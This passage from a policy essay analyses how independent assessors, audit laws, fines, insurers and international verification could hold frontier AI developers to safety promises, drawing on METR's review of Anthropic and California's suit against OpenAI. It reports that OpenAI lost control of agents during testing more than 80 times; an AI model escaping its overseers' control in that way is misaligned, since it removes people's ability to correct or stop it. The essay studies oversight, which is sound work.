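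The reply about standards is only partly convincing. The evaluators' letter had proposed some standards two months earlier, and Altman had set one when he said "employee-like". The right to ask for more interviews has some value, but OpenAI decides each request. So far the company has delivered much less than Altman promised. However, it calls this a first phase and has agreed with Transluce on a broader assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled.

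A pledge to admit verifiers has the same weakness as the builder's promise. Altman received credit for OpenAI's pledge in September, before the company settled the terms. At the time, the attack on Hugging Face was in the news and OpenAI badly needed people to trust it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best test so far of what an assessor can tell the public is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR did the work outside the embedding agreement, starting on 12 August, a month before the pledges, and finishing on 29 October, two weeks after Anthropic announced the new terms. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October.

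METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research into better AI. If it was, risky abilities might appear suddenly, before anyone had prepared for them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, most of which METR used to analyse data.

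The central measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, models improve in one year by roughly as much as they previously did in two.

The result depends considerably on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. One possible explanation for the lower figure is that earlier measurements understated how good Anthropic's models were, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only catching up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do.

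Overall, most METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

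Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for their own work. In interviews and informal Slack polls, the average answer among those using the company's most capable internal model was that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers such answers hard to interpret. They don't necessarily contradict METR's estimate, because someone who writes code twelve times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

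METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year. But uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reports that METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view. With another month, it might have changed its view again.

Even so, an outsider could hardly have produced this estimate. The models behind the acceleration were unreleased, and three of them had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading no longer works when the internal models are included. Access alone produced this large practical gain in *p*.

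### The early-warning threshold

METR also checked one of Anthropic's public claims. Anthropic's scaling policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could also read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

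METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Calling that "not yet 2" is accurate, but a reader would take it to mean a figure further below 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

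In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

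METR had publicly contradicted Anthropic before. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed that an earlier model posed very little risk of this kind, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. The company had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

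These reviews are good evidence that METR has not been captured. An assessor that cared most about keeping its access would probably not have pointed out a miscounted survey answer. The reviews are less reassuring about Anthropic. Karnofsky had argued that the promise to pause made honest reporting harder, but six months after Anthropic dropped that promise, its public report was still more reassuring than its private one. The difference was small and concerned a quantity that nobody can measure well, but it was in the direction one would expect when a company reports on itself.

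Anthropic responded on the day METR published its report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy, along with new safety and security steps. The report had led the company to promise a public answer, but McCandlish didn't say in the post whether Anthropic accepted that it might have crossed the threshold.

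### What Anthropic removed

METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR could disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

This was a change from the spring, when METR examined the risk of AI agents acting on their own inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. The later investigation covered how Anthropic improves its models, which is what a competitor would most like to know.

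Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. McCandlish admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the company withheld details of what was driving the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

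The argument about a road map is serious, because a report that warned of a race would defeat its purpose if it also taught everyone how to go faster. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making the same redactions, so we can't tell from its decision which reason mattered more. It was also preparing to sell its shares to the public later that month, and had good reason to care what investors read. In its favour, it did not stop METR from publishing a conclusion that contradicted Anthropic's own report.

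METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. The redactions also weaken the fear of being found out that keeps Strausz's certifier honest, because almost nobody outside Anthropic could find out if METR had misread the evidence. Giving a second assessor access to the same material would help, since two organisations are less likely to make the same mistake. The letter's condition about differing viewpoints also supports this.

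It isn't clear that the new terms would have prevented these redactions. Anthropic can now remove only narrowly defined kinds of information, and UA.News gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. But when it announced the terms, Anthropic also gave "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive information it can't share publicly. If the narrow categories include such information, METR's next report on the subject could have just as many gaps.

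### Whether a right to say "this was redacted" is leverage

An assessor that can announce a redaction can gain a little leverage over the developer, but only if readers react badly enough to hurt the developer. Suppose that publishing some evidence would cost a developer $30 million, and that a notice of its removal would cost $5 million in lost trust. The developer would remove the evidence and accept the notice. It would publish the evidence only if readers reacted to the notice almost as badly as to the evidence itself.

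Anthropic made the redactions knowing that METR could disclose that they existed. It must have expected that disclosure to harm it less than the redacted evidence would have.

Readers have good reason not to react strongly to a notice of redaction, because honest companies have secrets too. Suppose 100 developers have only trade secrets to protect and another 100 have evidence that would alarm the public. If 80 of the first group and 95 of the second redact something, a notice raises the chance that a developer is hiding something alarming from 50 to only 54 per cent. If stricter rules let only 20 of the first group redact anything, while the second group still finds a pretext as often as before, a notice raises the chance to 83 per cent.

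Readers learn much more if the assessor can also say whether a redaction was justified. In the earlier example, 175 developers redact something under the looser rules. Suppose the assessor objects to 8 of the 80 redactions that protect only trade secrets and to 76 of the 95 that hide something alarming.

| What the reader learns | Chance that the developer is hiding something alarming |
|---|---|
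| Nothing about redactions | 50% |
| The developer redacted something | 54% |
| It redacted something and the assessor objects | 90% |
| It redacted something and the assessor does not object | 21% |

METR's October agreement with Anthropic gives it this right, which makes the agreement considerably more valuable than a bare right to disclose. Apollo and Transluce can explain how a redaction affected their conclusions. That is useful, but a justified redaction can also badly damage a report.

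The right to object is also easier to abuse or lose. A timid assessor may never use it, and one that objects to everything will soon be ignored. Even a well-founded objection reveals only that something is wrong, so a court or regulator would still need the evidence to learn what it is.

### What the terms do to a developer's incentives

These details matter for the developer that could gain $20 million by skipping a two-month delay. Suppose regulators, customers and investors could together cost it $120 million, and there is an even chance they would do so once they had proof. Their combined leverage is then $60 million. The public has no dealings with the company worth protecting, so *v* is zero.

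| Situation | Chance of proof (*p*) | Expected loss | Does the developer keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assessor | 0.1 | $6 million | No |
| An assessor who can publish the evidence | 0.6 | $36 million | Yes |
| The same assessor, but redactions leave outsiders convinced only half as often | 0.3 | $18 million | No |

The assessor in the last row knows as much as the one in the second row. Only proof held by someone who can punish the developer counts in the inequality, so a developer can give an assessor excellent access and still lose very little by breaking its promise.

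OpenAI's rule that Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models is the clearest case of this. Transluce may study at least one such model, but the public will not see the results. METR's most important finding at Anthropic relied on scores from unreleased models, so METR could not have published it under Transluce's terms. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and some of the risks that most worry assessors arise at that stage.

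The rules on talking to employees affect *p* at an earlier point. An engineer who is worried about a test and is not on OpenAI's approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must bring in OpenAI before taking the conversation further. Few people will report their employer to an outsider on those terms. Apollo can publish what an approved employee reveals only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can find the same information elsewhere. OpenAI may refuse to confirm a remark for an innocent reason, such as the employee being mistaken. Apollo may at least disclose the refusal, which makes it much like a redaction.

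Transluce has one advantage that may partly make up for its narrow access. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can also bring complaints to the committee. The committee presumably has far more leverage over the company than readers of the redacted public report. But *q* may still be low, because the directors would have to act against their own company on the strength of a report that nobody outside could read, and no one would know if they did nothing.

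Short contracts may affect an assessor's honesty more than the formal rules about editing do. Transluce will finish its six weeks in January and write its report just as it negotiates for broader access. OpenAI can put pressure on an assessor in that position by offering less access next time, even without a right to dismiss it. METR is in a stronger position because it works with several developers and relies on donations, so no single company can put it out of business. But it needs access to do this work, and each developer decides whether to grant it.

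None of the published terms penalizes a developer for breaking a safety promise. The one small penalty an assessor can impose is to resign publicly and say why. The developer would then lose whatever trust the assessor's presence had earned it, which could be a lot if the company had just publicized the arrangement. But resigning also hurts the assessor, which gives up the access that made it worth listening to. In this it is a little like the Indian bards who wounded themselves to shame a chief. Losing an assessor would also matter less to a developer with four than to a developer with only one.

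## Where leverage over AI developers could come from

An assessor who proves that a developer broke a promise can do little more than say so. But an attorney general can sue the developer, an insurer can raise its premiums, and customers can leave. Whether each of these parties deters the developer depends on how much they could make it lose, *c*, and how likely they are to act, *q*.

In the two-month delay example, a developer that breaks its promise gains $20 million if its rivals wait and $200 million if they don't. These numbers are invented, but they give a rough scale for judging real penalties.

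### The first audit laws

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until a year later. These duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

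The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, requires the auditor to report each year whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departure from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials the job reasonably requires, without redactions, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may limit note-taking.

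The developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire another the next year, much as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Before publishing the auditor's report, the developer may also remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, though it must describe and justify each redaction. The attorney general, the only official who can seek a fine when a developer violates its framework, receives the edited version and so starts with less evidence than the auditor had. The developer must keep a full copy, which the attorney general could presumably demand in court.

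The fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the law gives victims no right to sue. If a developer gained $20 million from violations, the state would have to prove eight of them and win the maximum fine for each, $22 million in all, to exceed that gain. The fines also apply when a developer breaks its own framework, but a developer worried about fines can write a framework that promises less. It can also change an existing framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

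New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same maximum fines, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An amendment reduced them from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's existing law caps fines at $1 million per violation. Neither state requires an audit, but a new office in New York's financial regulator can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the state could add requirements.

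California's two newest laws, both approved on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors instead of developers. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to set up a process for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If somebody sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that met the standards is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. A developer that expects lawsuits therefore has a modest reason to get such an audit.

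From January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, bans unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state AI law. The state can strike an auditor off the register for breaking independence rules and refer the case to the attorney general (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). This gives the state leverage over a dishonest auditor, who could no longer sell these audits in California. The law doesn't increase what a developer loses by breaking its word, but it makes the audit more believable to anyone who might punish the developer.

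### Fines large enough to matter

The European Union can impose much heavier penalties. Its AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, and those with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint experts to evaluate it, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluators.

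In the United States, a June 2026 draft federal bill came closer to this than any state law has. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. If a regulator treated the skipped delay as a single violation lasting 60 days, the developer could owe $60 million.

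The table shows how likely proof and punishment together (*pq*) would have to be for each maximum fine to deter the developer on its own. It assumes annual revenue of $20 billion.

| Rule | Maximum fine | *pq* needed if the gain is $20 million | *pq* needed if the gain is $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| Federal draft, 60 days | $60 million | 1 in 3 | Cannot deter |
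| EU AI Act | $600 million | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3 |

Only the European fine is big enough to hold back a developer whose rivals are pressing ahead. The Commission has had this power for only a few months, so there is little record for estimating *q*. It may hesitate to fine an American company heavily if it fears trade retaliation, or if developers might keep their best models out of Europe. It also has to find that the company broke the AI Act, and not every broken promise violates the Act.

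Congress could also weaken the state laws. The June draft included a three-year override of state rules on how companies build AI models. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require review by independent verification organisations. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a sponsor's office expected the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized". Such a bill, if passed in 2027, could replace the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Whether that helped or hurt the public would depend on whether the final law backed the federal audits with fines like those in the draft.

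The elections of November 2026 probably raised the chance that someone will act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee with subpoena power can raise *p* even if it never passes a law. Democrats also gained the attorney general's office in five states, although a new attorney general can do little with a weak statute.

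### California against OpenAI

Attorneys general can also use older and broader laws. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI named its four assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for public nuisance and under the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

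The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, so how the court counts violations may matter more than whether OpenAI loses. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations and fined both named OpenAI entities for each, the total would be only $400,000. If it counted every customer misled by a false statement, and there were a million of them, a single defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

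The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. By itself, such an order would only take back the gain. A developer that gained $20 million and had an even chance of escaping the order would expect to lose $10 million, so it would still profit from breaking its promise. Bonta also seeks court orders to change how OpenAI operates, and these could cost the company far more. If a judge had to approve its testing arrangements, each later model might come out months late.

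OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. That other labs have the same problem doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. But the complaint about being singled out does raise a real difficulty, because much of the public evidence against OpenAI came from OpenAI. If the company that discloses most is the one that gets sued, others will learn to disclose less, and *p* will fall. Laws such as the one in Illinois partly address this by making it an offence not to report a serious incident, though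 the penalty for a first offence is at most $1 million.

No court had ruled on the case when these reports appeared. The filing is some evidence that *q* is above zero even where a government depends on the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI-related companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, but only after a notorious attack on a named victim. A prosecutor would have a much weaker case against a developer that quietly skipped a safety test.

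### Insurers, customers and investors

An insurer that has to pay when an AI system causes harm has a good reason to ask for evidence before it sells a policy. If it charges a developer $30 million a year after a clean audit and $45 million otherwise, a bad audit costs the developer $15 million a year. The insurer is quite likely to impose the increase because it earns money by doing so, which is a simpler motive than any licensing board or foreign guarantor has.

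*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments strengthen this pressure by quickly settling insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from policies, and by requiring developers with public contracts to hold explicit cover for such risks. Without that requirement, a developer that dislikes an insurer's terms can go uninsured. The paper's many contributors include staff of an AI insurance company and of organisations that assess developers, which would gain business from the proposals. The proposals therefore need close scrutiny, though these contributors also know the work best.

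Insurance is better at preventing moderate losses than disasters. Like a guarantor with limited assets, an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has too little reason to prevent an accident costing $100 billion. Insurers can price the risk that an agent damages a client's files, because there will be many such claims, but they have almost no data on the risk that a model helps someone start an epidemic.

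Large customers could cost a developer more than an insurer could, but they are less likely to act. A bank that has built its software around one company's model would pay a lot to switch, and nobody would compensate it for punishing a breach that harmed the public. If one bank leaves, the developer can offer the others a discount, as the medieval ruler could with merchants who ignored an embargo. A government can avoid this problem by making one rule for all its agencies. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audits into public purchasing, with the strongest rules for uses such as health and defence. A developer that failed its audit would then lose every public contract covered by the rule, and no single official would have to decide to stop buying from it.

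Investors have great power over a company that needs their money for data centres. Once its shares trade publicly, people who bought them at an inflated price can also sue over false statements. But investors mainly want the shares to rise, so they may punish an accident or a lie that a court is likely to punish, and reward the company for skipping a costly delay. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast worried safety researchers, but it could look like good news to a shareholder.

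### Assessors who refuse

While audits are voluntary, a developer can lose only some trust if an assessor refuses bad terms or resigns in public. A legal duty to hire an auditor makes refusal more damaging. If every competent auditor turned down an Illinois developer's terms, the developer would be breaking the law. But the state could fine it only $1 million for a first violation, so the auditors' refusal would cost it little more than that unless customers or insurers also reacted.

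Auditors would also have to stay united. One that needs work may accept terms that others have refused, as Bruges hoped Cologne would. The open letter on embedded evaluators set out common conditions, but it can't stop a new firm from ignoring them. A public register could help, because a state could require registered auditors to have minimum access and the freedom to publish. AB 1405 already requires registered auditors to be independent, but its powers address misconduct by auditors, not bad terms offered by developers.

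Pooled funding would make it easier for an assessor to refuse, because it wouldn't lose its income by quarrelling with one company. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of the auditors.

Suppose developers with combined annual revenue of $60 billion paid 0.1 per cent of it into a fund. The fund would have $60 million a year, enough for eight audits at $7.5 million each, and its managers could assign auditors at random. If contributions were voluntary, though, the largest developer could threaten to stop paying after a bad report, and the fund would depend on it much as an auditor depends on a client. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering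 its law, but the money doesn't pay for audits.

### Adding up the penalties

Several weak pressures may together be enough to make a developer keep its promise. All the numbers in the following case are invented. The developer can again gain $20 million by skipping the two-month delay while its rivals wait, and *v* is zero.

| Who reacts to proof | Cost to the developer (*c*) | Chance of reacting (*q*) | Leverage (*q* × *c*) |
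|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | $1 million | 0.5 | $0.5 million |
| Insurer | $15 million | 0.8 | $12 million |
| Government buyers | $40 million | 0.25 | $10 million |
| European Commission | $600 million | 0.05 | $30 million |
| Total | | | $52.5 million |

The inequality *v* + *pqc* ≥ *g* becomes *p* × 52.5 ≥ 20, so the developer keeps its promise if the chance of proof is at least 38 per cent, which a good assessor might achieve. Without the Commission, the total leverage is $22.5 million and the chance of proof must be at least 89 per cent, which is much harder to achieve. The state fine barely changes either result.

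If the rivals are not waiting, the developer gains $200 million by breaking its promise, and would be better off doing so even if the breach were certain to be proved. Deterring it would take nearly four times as much leverage. A rule that made all developers wait would reduce the gain to $20 million again. Governments therefore have a strong reason to impose the same duty on every developer, regardless of the size of the fines.

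### What an audit lets a reader conclude

The value of *p* depends on how thorough an audit is and on whether the company could have fooled the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The table summarizes each level, and the entry for the third is based on the paper's general description of the higher levels.

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader can conclude |
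|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at a particular system | The system probably has the reported properties, if the company's information was right |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the company | The company's wider practices, and not just one model, appear to match its claims |
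| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of systems and procedures | The claims probably hold even if some of the company's information was wrong |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception serious enough to matter | The claims hold even if the company tried to hide the truth |

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's later arrangement with Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in some ways, since METR works inside Anthropic and can compare the company's private and public claims. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically and organisationally feasible. Rival governments would want AAL-4 before relying on a treaty, because each would have to assume the other might cheat.

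A reader also needs to know when an audit stops being valid. The paper warns that parts of a correct audit may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models. It recommends that audits state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. An eleven-month-old Illinois report may reveal very little about the model a company is running today, though it may still be a good guide to whether the company's managers follow their own rules.

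### When the parties do not trust one another

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's promises about AI, assuming that a well-funded state may try to cheat. They consider three things a country might want to verify: where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used in a banned training run, and whether a test result came from the model in question.

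Inspectors would start with chips because training needs a great many of them and few companies can make them. They could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. The operator would then have to account for how the chips were used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If a banned run needs 2 million chip-hours and inspectors can confirm how 6 million were used, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for the run. But two such data centres would have 2.4 million unexplained chip-hours, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors would therefore have to watch fairly small data centres too.

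The methods differ in how much they ask of the party under inspection.

| Method | What the inspected party must allow | How ready it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Entry to data centres | Usable at once |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Little, if chip makers cooperate and nobody smuggles chips | Needs an early start |
| Chips that report their own location | No visits, but the chips must resist tampering | Needs better chip security |
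| Limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips | Physical access and monitoring, but no sight of its code | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Re-running part of the declared work | Use of its code in a data centre both sides trust | Difficult |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Contact with staff, or at least no successful retaliation | Strong precedents |

Tracking chips from the factory and hearing from whistleblowers depend least on a developer's goodwill. A chip maker can report a sale, and an employee can report a danger, without the developer's consent. Illinois protects employees responsible for addressing serious safety risks when they report dangers or violations to the state. These methods still need someone's cooperation, and Scher and Thiergart conclude that international verification would need a lot of political will and some participation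 by the inspected countries.

Most of the detection methods studied needed years of research before they could be used. The proposed scheme covers only detection, not enforcement, so it could end up like the inspections in North Korea, where the Security Council had proof and did little. The problem is easier with a domestic developer, because its government can order it to admit inspectors, which no government can do to a foreign rival.

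### Agreements with government institutes

Some developers already deal directly with governments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to share with it.

An agreement with a government institute can carry more leverage over a developer than a contract with a private assessor. The government is a customer, writes the laws and can open an investigation. It may also hold classified information about weapons that a private assessor could not use. The developer expects to deal with the government for years, which is one condition for a direct tie. So a bad test result may lead a developer to add safeguards before release, even though the institute itself can't impose a fine.

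The institute's findings create leverage only if they reach an official who is prepared to use them. A government that wants its national companies to stay ahead may prefer a quick release, and a developer can end a voluntary arrangement when the tests become inconvenient. The June draft would have established the American centre in law, with $300 million over three years and a role in overseeing developers. This would have made the centre less dependent on the companies' consent.

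The public has a further problem because it isn't a party to these agreements. If the results stay private, a developer may announce that the government tested its model, and outsiders can't find out what the tests showed or whether the developer acted on them. The risk grows when an agreement replaces public duties. A separate Illinois bill would let certain agreements with a federal agency replace part of a developer's duty under that bill, if its safety protocol was similar enough. The Illinois audit law is stricter. Morrison Foerster points out that following federal rules satisfies it only if those rules also require independent audits, which the California and New York laws do not require.

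### Objections to mandatory audits

Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. This is a reasonable worry, because a company that must buy an audit will look for a cheap and undemanding one, and an auditor can check a list of documents without learning whether anyone reads them. Gujarat's auditors did worse than that for years, but their reports improved quickly under new rules on how they were selected, paid and checked. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises American accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Illinois law provides for neither such a body nor repeat checks, so the worry applies fairly strongly to it.

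Audits could also protect the biggest companies from competition. An audit costing $5 million would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.025 per cent for one earning $20 billion. Saxena quotes Congressman Sam Liccardo as saying that large developers already support third-party auditing. They may support it because it is sensible, because it hurts smaller rivals, or both. The $500 million threshold spares most young companies, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. A levy based on revenue would spread the cost of audits more fairly.

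The hardest objection to answer is that an auditor who certifies a model as safe may be claiming knowledge that nobody has. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing as still in its early stages, and warn that inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties of an AI system even if they solve every problem of access and security.

But an auditor can check a great deal without settling that question. Ordinary evidence is enough to show whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it stopped training when it said it had, and who overruled a warning. The Illinois audit consists mostly of such checks, because it covers compliance with the law and the developer's own framework. A clean report would not mean that the developer's models are safe, and a developer whose framework requires very little could earn one easily.
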